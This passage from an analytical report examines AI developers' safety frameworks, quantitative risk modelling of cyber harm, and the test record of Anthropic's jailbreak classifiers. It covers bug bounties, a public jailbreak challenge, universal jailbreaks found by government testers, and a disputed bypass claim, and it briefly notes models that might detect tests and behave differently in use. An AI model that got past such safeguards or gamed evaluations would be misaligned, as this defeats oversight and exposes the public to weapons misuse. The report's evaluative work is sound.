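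| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" |

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed requirements. In May 2025 it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, along with Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes these documents for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

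Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from July 2026, Anthropic plans to keep its safeguards against known weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, with filters at least as robust as its first ones. Someone could compare the old and new filters by running the same attacks against both, but the plan sets no limit on how often either may fail. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that even well-funded teams be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models", but gives no figure for "unlikely" or "reliably".

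OpenAI's Critical level has a more detailed trigger, but it also depends on judgement. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how often the model's exploits must work, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree on the level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the cyber threshold, two weeks before the company placed the model at Critical.

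OpenAI's safeguards are vague in the same way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but AI Lab Watch objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. OpenAI kept this framework as the foundation when it explained its compliance with Californian and European law in May 2026. It announced a rewrite in August as models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

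Google DeepMind's thresholds come closest to a statement about harm. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its size and adding the results. But Google gives no figure for "severe", so nobody can calculate whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has had trouble applying its own verbal thresholds. As Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic said in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold for known weapons. Read literally, the threshold for novel weapons would already have covered "many models". Anthropic said this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. The threshold for novel weapons in version 3.4 is more specific but still describes an ability, namely whether a model can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise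 have to recruit.

Differences between frameworks also affect whether a model gets a tier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. In tests on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at High and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber tier to assign it.

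### Figures for progress and severity

The frameworks contain some numbers, mostly for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year.

Anterola and colleagues show that these thresholds can be equivalent. Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the normal rate brings 24, so both gain 12 months. They propose a common threshold of five times a developer's earlier trend for at least three months, and calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times. Outsiders could repeat this calculation from published test scores. But the threshold determines only when a developer should add safeguards, not how much harm those safeguards may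 let through.

Some AI companies give figures for the severity of harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For misuse, xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Neither company combines its figures with an acceptable probability, so they don't set a limit on risk.

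### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored each part from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would score 54%.

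| Criterion | Scores |
|---|---|
| Defining a risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
| Tolerance that combines probability and severity | None above 10% |
| Numerical thresholds for the level of risk | 8 of 12 developers at 10% or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Numerical thresholds for security | Google DeepMind 50%, only one other above 0% |
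| Showing that safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%, OpenAI and Meta 25% |

A requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed would have counted as a numerical threshold for safeguards. Google DeepMind's 50% figure for security is a partial exception to the lack of such thresholds. The company pairs its capability thresholds with RAND's security levels, which are graded but are not failure rates.

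The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. They also depend on what assessors choose to reward. Meta scored 21% overall here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk models and helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve developers, so their preference for numerical criteria is unsurprising. But others can easily check whether a public document lacks a figure. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The rewrite of that policy would probably not have raised Anthropic's scores on these criteria, because it replaced a promise of acceptable risk with a call for strong arguments.

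### Estimating harm from capability

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, propose a way to supply the missing numbers. They object that current thresholds measure a model's capabilities, which are only a source of risk. Their method estimates harm by multiplying how often people start a harmful sequence of events by the probability that they complete it and by the damage if they do.

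The first step is to choose scenarios. For cyber-attacks, Murray and colleagues found 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and selected a smaller set that seemed realistic and likely to change with AI. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage, and the loss from a successful attack. They then estimated these quantities for a world without AI, using past attacks and expert review. To check the review process on a small scale, they gave an expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert challenged all three, which shows that he was paying attention but doesn't establish that the other nine were right.

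The fourth and fifth steps link the scenario to a model's test scores. Experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop this malware with a model's help if a given coding task were the hardest the model could solve. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. The last step is a simulation that draws many values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. A developer could then say, for example, that a model has a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage a year.

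An estimate like this has an advantage over a phrase such as "significant uplift" because it can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses do not change, its modelers have to explain why. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that such models could support measurable "red lines" for intolerable risk. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate their models properly. They considered using incident reports as an input, but these were too scarce, so they relied on benchmarks instead. Their output is therefore mostly expert judgement expressed as numbers.

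### The cyber calculation, step by step

Anterola and colleagues use this approach to examine how much additional harm a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would cause each year under different kinds of release.

The starting estimate is that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from a study that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of victims with spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report.

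The second step divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware against large companies, for instance, accounts for 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and a loss of $4 million per success:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion.

Anterola and colleagues chose the values of these three inputs for all ten kinds of attack, rather than measuring them, so that the losses would add up to $500 billion.

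They then assume that AI adds 10% more ransomware attempts against large companies, or 5,000 a year, and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 60% comes from 6 successes in 10 runs of a 32-step attack on the simulated company network. Repeating the calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives a total of $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model over the internet.

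The fourth step multiplies this harm by an exposure factor for each kind of release. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for publishing the model's weights. Safety filters reduce the factor to between 0.45 and 0.6, depending on the attacker, and restricting access to vetted customers reduces it to between 0.001 and 0.09. The estimated harm is $135.8 billion with open weights, $39.3 billion with filters and $0.32 billion with access restricted to vetted customers.

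Finally, they divide an acceptable level of harm, $1 billion a year, by the harm under public access. The result, 1/67.9, means that safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly losses without AI | $500 billion | Estimate from surveys and spending data |
| Attempts, success rates and losses for ten kinds of attack | Various | Assumed, to match the total |
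| Additional attempts due to AI | 2% to 20% | Assumed |
| Success of additional ransomware and data theft against large companies | 60% | Test on a simulated network |
| Success of other additional attacks | 0.1% to 30% | Assumed |
| Exposure under each kind of release | About 0 to 2 | Assumed |
| Acceptable harm | $1 billion a year | Borrowed from a Californian law |

Of these inputs, only the first estimates real losses and only the 60% comes from testing the model. The 60% is also a poor guide to attacks on real companies. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the success rates for each stage of a similar attack and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much, but did not resolve the difference.

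The model's measured ability has little effect on the estimated harm. If the model had failed all ten simulated attacks, which are the main test, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the inputs are assumptions. The calculation is therefore a poor basis for deciding which models need a stricter tier.

The total likely contains errors in both directions. Anterola and colleagues leave out the use of AI for defence, which they estimate could reduce the total to $30.7 billion if it prevented three-quarters of the additional harm from common crimes. They also count only additional attacks. Their assumptions would imply another $96.5 billion if existing attackers reached the same higher success rates on the six kinds of attack where AI helps most.

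Their conclusion about public access holds despite much of this uncertainty, since even the lowest estimate of yearly cybercrime gives $13.6 billion of additional harm. Their $1 billion limit is harder to defend. They acknowledge that the Californian law uses that figure for property damage from a single incident, while their calculation adds up many small crimes over a year. The result for vetted customers is also fragile, because exposure factors just over three times as high would put the additional harm above the limit.

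Checking the forecast against actual losses would also be hard. The additional $67.9 billion is 14% of the estimated baseline, but the true baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A consistent yearly survey might detect such a rise, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from other changes in crime.

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a model's completion rate on the simulated attack, not on the dollar figures. They would require stricter safeguards once that rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With the interval they use, a single success always meets this condition, so the chance of triggering the rule depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 runs and a 95% chance in 60.

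The proposal includes no numerical target for biological weapons. Attacks are so rare that there is almost no baseline, and no test covers the whole process from planning to release. An attacker who gets useful information from the model may also fail at the physical steps.

### A target in the style of a SIL

The SIL bands in railway signalling are rates per hour. Safeguards against misuse act when someone tries to get past them, so a rate per attempt is more useful. A developer could write this target for a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon:

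*When a person with basic technical training spends up to 40 hours seeking such help from the public version of the model, the chance of obtaining usable help must be below 1 in 100.*

The figures are invented, but a developer could test the target. If testers made 299 independent attempts and all of them failed, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 1 in 100. The attempts would take about 12,000 hours, or six people working full-time for a year. If one attempt succeeded, the developer would need 473 attempts in total to make the same claim. Specialists would have to agree beforehand on what counts as usable help, because nobody could test an answer by building the weapon.

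The target would still not say how often attacks happen. For that, a developer needs two more quantities:

attacks per year = serious attempts per year × chance of obtaining usable help × chance that the help leads to an attack.

With 200 serious attempts a year, a 1 in 100 chance that each obtains help and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the help leads to an attack, there would be one attack every 500 years on average. Testing can estimate only the chance of obtaining help. Monitoring reveals some of the serious attempts, but mostly the careless ones, and nobody has observed how often help leads to an attack. If the number of attempts and the chance that help leads to an attack could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate would range from one attack every five years to one every 50,000.

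The rate per attempt also leaves out some dangerous failures. A universal jailbreak would make later attempts succeed together, and a thief with the model's weights would not face the filters at all. The exposure factor in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows why theft needs a separate limit:

exposure = access × capability retained × speed of use × chance of avoiding detection + leakage.

Because leakage is added at the end, better filters cannot compensate for it. If stolen copies alone create 2% of the exposure that public access would, no improvement in the other four terms can bring the total down to 1.5%. A developer that reported only its jailbreak rate would omit this exposure, much as a railway supplier would understate risk by calculating hardware failures and leaving out software bugs.

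### Reasons for not setting numbers

The main reason Anthropic gives is that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in detail yet which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. It also wants to leave room for different ways of achieving safety. This is a good reason not to fix a list of tests and filters years ahead, but a weaker reason not to set a limit on failures, because a developer could still choose and change its methods under such a limit.

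Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting, or with models that may learn to detect and manipulate tests. But a developer could set a target without guaranteeing results. It could state a failure rate for a named version of its safeguards, give the date of the test, and repeat the test when attackers find new methods. Models that manipulate tests are a harder problem, because a model might do well in a test but behave differently in use.

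Third, Anthropic argues that if it paused to add safeguards while less careful companies continued, the world could become less safe. This reason may justify refusing to promise a limit on the total risk from AI, which no single company controls, but it does not explain why Anthropic gives no figure for how often its own safeguards may fail.

Google DeepMind gives a narrower reason, quoted by Stelling and colleagues. It sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) because its thresholds for them are exploratory.

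The best argument against numerical targets is that nobody can yet measure some of the relevant quantities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that numerical methods are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped. It offers a less precise alternative in Britain's National Risk Register, which sorts threats into broad bands of likelihood and impact. An unmeasurable target could also mislead, as the SIL figures do when people apply them to software. This argument is strong for the yearly number of biological attacks but weak for the share of test attempts that get past a filter, because a developer can measure that share before releasing a model.

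## The test record of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic has measured how often testers get past its filters for ASL-3, the tier it introduced in May 2025, and no other AI safeguard tier has as full a public test record. But Anthropic set no pass mark for these tests. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company could not base a precise target on real-world statistics, because nobody has established how likely AI is to help someone make the weapons ASL-3 is meant to guard against. Anthropic therefore interpreted its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm.

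### The layers

Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need a model's help with dozens of questions, over weeks or months, to make a weapon. That would require a jailbreak that works on most questions, still gives accurate answers, and keeps working. The layers of ASL-3 safeguards aim to make these requirements harder to meet in different ways.

The real-time classifiers are the first layer of defense, and at launch they targeted only biological weapons. The slower offline monitoring and the bug bounty back them up, and hired firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Access controls let some customers use the model without the classifiers' blocking, once Anthropic has checked that they are genuine and handle information securely. Rapid response means retraining the classifiers when a new jailbreak appears. These safeguards add to those of the tier below,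 ASL-2, under which Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses automated tools to detect misuse.

Anthropic tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. After it trained a classifier on variations of the first half, the success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building and evaluating the new classifier took less than three hours, though deploying one can take days. In one test set, the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

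From this and other evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or between 37 and 73 days a year. This is a rare numerical forecast about a safeguard tier that observation could prove wrong. Outsiders will struggle to check it, because they would need to know when each jailbreak became public, how well it worked, and when Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed them. Anthropic could publish dates and counts while sensibly keeping the methods secret.

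### The bounties and the public challenge

In each of Anthropic's main tests, participants tried to get detailed answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions. The first two results below come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the third comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty, ten questions | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
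| Public challenge, February 2025, eight questions | 339 participants, over 300,000 interactions, about 3,700 hours | Four teams answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Newer classifiers, published January 2026, eight questions | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | One jailbreak answered at least six questions, none answered all eight |

HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the four winning teams shared $55,000. Anthropic judged a second team's jailbreak to be borderline universal. The other two teams needed different jailbreaks for different questions.

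The 1.2% success rate implied by four winners among 339 participants has little meaning. The 339 include only people who got past the classifiers on the first question. Most of them also stopped early. Participants averaged about 11 hours each, whereas every winner needed at least 33 hours and the winners averaged 50. If everyone had persisted for 50 hours, many more might have won.

Hours of effort make a better denominator. The challenge produced one success per 925 hours and one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700. The first bounty produced no universal jailbreaks, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, so the two results don't conflict. But comparing these rates means assuming that a beginner's hour is equal to an expert's and that people don't improve with practice. In the challenge, all four winning teams succeeded in the last two days, after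 five days without a winner. The published totals also don't show how many people kept trying for, say, 40 hours, which is information that a target for success per attempt would require.

The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by testing the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it would respond to jailbreaks it discovered.

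In other ways, the challenge results may overstate how robust the deployed system is. The questions were about chemical weapons, while the first deployed classifiers covered biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and designed to block fewer harmless questions, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might make them less robust. Before deployment, Anthropic tested them on 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, and they blocked 99.7%. This is good evidence that known attacks would fail, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

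### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared four classifier systems by counting high-risk jailbreaks. They defined these as attacks that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the last column assume that every query is an independent trial.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | 95% interval |
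|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| The same, with a first check inside the model | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last of the four systems as the most robust. Its jailbreak rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, testers would still find no more than one of the 14 jailbreaks in the newer one about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large in their favour would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but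 not that the last one is the best. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the classifiers guarded different models.

The reduction in computation is clearer than the gain in robustness. The last system adds 3.5% as much computation as the first did, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows how much the results depend on the testers. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the third system, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

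### Government testers

Government experts have also bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. These included universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic did not report how many vulnerabilities the testers found or how many hours they spent. The testers had internal documents and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so their success is better evidence of what a very well-informed attacker could do than of what an ordinary one could.

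According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, this took them 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. UK AISI does not name the two systems, so the increase cannot be attributed to ASL-3 in particular, but it lists Anthropic's classifiers among the measures behind such progress. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". As software does more of the searching for jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a less useful measure of how hard a safeguard is to defeat.

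### From a jailbreak to harm

For a jailbreak to end in harm, someone has to defeat the safeguards, get answers that help with an attack, attempt the attack, and succeed. The bounties and government tests cover only the first step. A few trials have measured whether the answers help, but there is still no data on the last two steps.

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce poor help. Anthropic asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day.

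With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that lowered its score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. The best jailbreaks may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and a serious attacker would look for those.

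People with a good written plan can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of practical work, in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

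The models available in this trial included Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured the value of help that ASL-3 tries to withhold. If that help had no value to novices, blocking it could not have prevented any harm by them, however well the classifiers worked.

The result is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

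Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also used mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help more. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, so they may have got less from it than a practised user would. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain their own materials. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

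AI seems to help novices more with planning laboratory work than with doing it. UK AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The gap between the two studies suggests that a developer that judges danger by written plans could overestimate how many people would succeed in practice, but the studies used different people, tasks and models, so the comparison is not conclusive.

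### When a surrogate measure predicts harm

The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak is a surrogate measure, and a well-known example from medicine shows how such measures can mislead. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed in an initial phase received either the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs had died (63 of 755), more than double the 3.5% on placebo (26 of 743).

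A surrogate is reliable when a treatment affects the outcome only by changing the surrogate. The CAST drugs also harmed the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats did not capture. Researchers gain confidence in a surrogate by comparing it with the outcome across many trials, as they did for blood pressure. Drugs that lower blood pressure have repeatedly reduced strokes.

Time to a jailbreak is in one respect a better measure than irregular heartbeats, which are only a warning sign, because defeating the safeguards is a necessary step on one path to harm. If that step becomes hard enough, fewer people will complete it. But the measure covers only that path. Anthropic lists others, including stealing the model's weights, abusing a vetted customer's account, and asking innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to dangerous help. An attacker could also switch to another company's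 model. With these alternatives available, doubling the time it takes to defeat the classifiers might prevent very little harm.

A safeguard tier can also have a side effect, as the CAST drugs did, because passing the tests allows Anthropic to release a dangerous model that its 2025 policy would otherwise have kept inside the company. If the safeguards work less well in use than in tests, the tier could increase harm even as its test results improve.

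Even when attackers have to get past the classifiers, harm may not fall in proportion to the added time this takes. An increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours would probably deter most idle users, but 7 hours is a small part of a project that lasts months, and later attackers can skip even that work if someone shares a universal jailbreak. To learn how the time needed to defeat a safeguard relates to harm, researchers would have to compare the harm under several safeguards that take different amounts of time to defeat. They have those times for some systems but no useful counts of harm.

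### The missing test of the lower tier

To test the comparative claim about ASL-3, researchers would also need results for ASL-2. The closest available comparison is an automated test that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Because the model was the same in both cases, confounding by indication cannot explain the difference, and the result is good evidence that the classifiers stop most attacks of this kind. But Anthropic generated the attacks in advance, so nobody was adapting to what the classifiers blocked. A model without classifiers also differs somewhat from ASL-2, which includes automated misuse detection and its own bounty.

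In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that human attackers on his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for less protected kinds of harmful request. This comparison again uses a single model, and also the same testers, so the thirtyfold difference is probably due largely to the additional safeguards. Some of it may come from the subject, since UK AISI notes that filters work more easily on topics with few innocent uses. Davies did not name the model, and he called time a "pretty rough metric".

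Neither comparison had skilled people try to break ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards with the same questions, rewards and time. Anthropic wrote that universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when it drew up the ASL-3 standard. This claim is plausible and consistent with UK AISI's 10-minute result, but it is not a measurement of ASL-2 safeguards.

A direct comparison of ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards would need few testers because the difference is probably large. Anthropic could give ten skilled testers the same model and randomly assign five to each tier. If all five broke ASL-2 within a day and none broke ASL-3, a split like this would occur by chance 1 time in 252. The data may already exist, because Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded.

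## One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic has offered customers one model under two levels of safeguards since June 2026. On 1 September it released the second such pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights, so any difference in what they will do for a user comes from the safeguards. Comparing them would therefore avoid the usual problem that the most dangerous models have the strictest safeguards.

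### Who gets which version

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The general public | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists |
| Cybersecurity | May look for flaws in source code; filters block writing exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws | Looser filters for vetted defenders |
| Biology | Filters block research and development in the life sciences | Looser filters for vetted scientists |

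An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. When Fable's filters block a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at launch. Life scientists with access get looser biology filters but keep all the other safeguards, so there are more than two configurations.

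Fable's cyber filter works in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate model. That second model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

The filters fired consistently in Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits for Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Results like these are good evidence of how much ability the safeguards withhold from someone who doesn't try to get around them, but they don't measure harm.

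### The June release and the suspension

The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) says the project had roughly 200 partners in more than fifteen countries.

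An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, though Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Soon after the launch, a researcher called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards by prompting several agents. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*) and argued that the technique had not bypassed the model's classifiers (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). The dispute affects how failures are counted, because some people would count any harmful output and others only an answer the filters were built to stop.

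Another claim led the US government to order Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer. A script run by the programmer Willison (2026) recorded his access ending at 9:59 pm.

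Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. This account comes only from Anthropic. Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

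Two months later, Anthropic allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code. An event much like the one behind the June suspension would therefore no longer count as a safeguard failure. A count of failures over the summer could fall for this reason alone, unless it used one definition throughout. Anthropic now rates jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily it becomes an attack and how easily others can discover it. Outsiders could use such a scale to count failures if they were able to apply it themselves.

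### Why the two versions look like an experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers compare similar people who received different treatments because of events the researchers didn't control. Fable and Mythos seem to offer one, since they share a model and a release date but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic could count the incidents under each, divide by usage, and attribute the difference in rates to the stricter filters.

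But only vetted users get Mythos, and vetting is meant to select people who are unlikely to cause harm. Suppose that 10 in every million sessions by vetted users are malicious and half of these succeed under Mythos's looser filters, making 5 harmful sessions per million. Suppose also that 400 in every million public sessions are malicious and Fable's filters let 5% of these succeed, making 20 per million. Fable's rate of harmful sessions would be four times that of Mythos, even though its filters had cut the success rate of malicious sessions from 50% to 5%.

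The groups also differ greatly in size. Anthropic spoke of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas Mythos 5 went to about 200 organisations. Even if none of the 200 had misused it, the misuse rate among such organisations could still be as high as 1.5%, the upper 95% confidence limit under the rule of three.

Vetting is also a safeguard, so a comparison of the two versions is between strict filters without vetting and looser filters with vetting. It could help a developer choose between those packages, but it can't isolate the effect of the filters.

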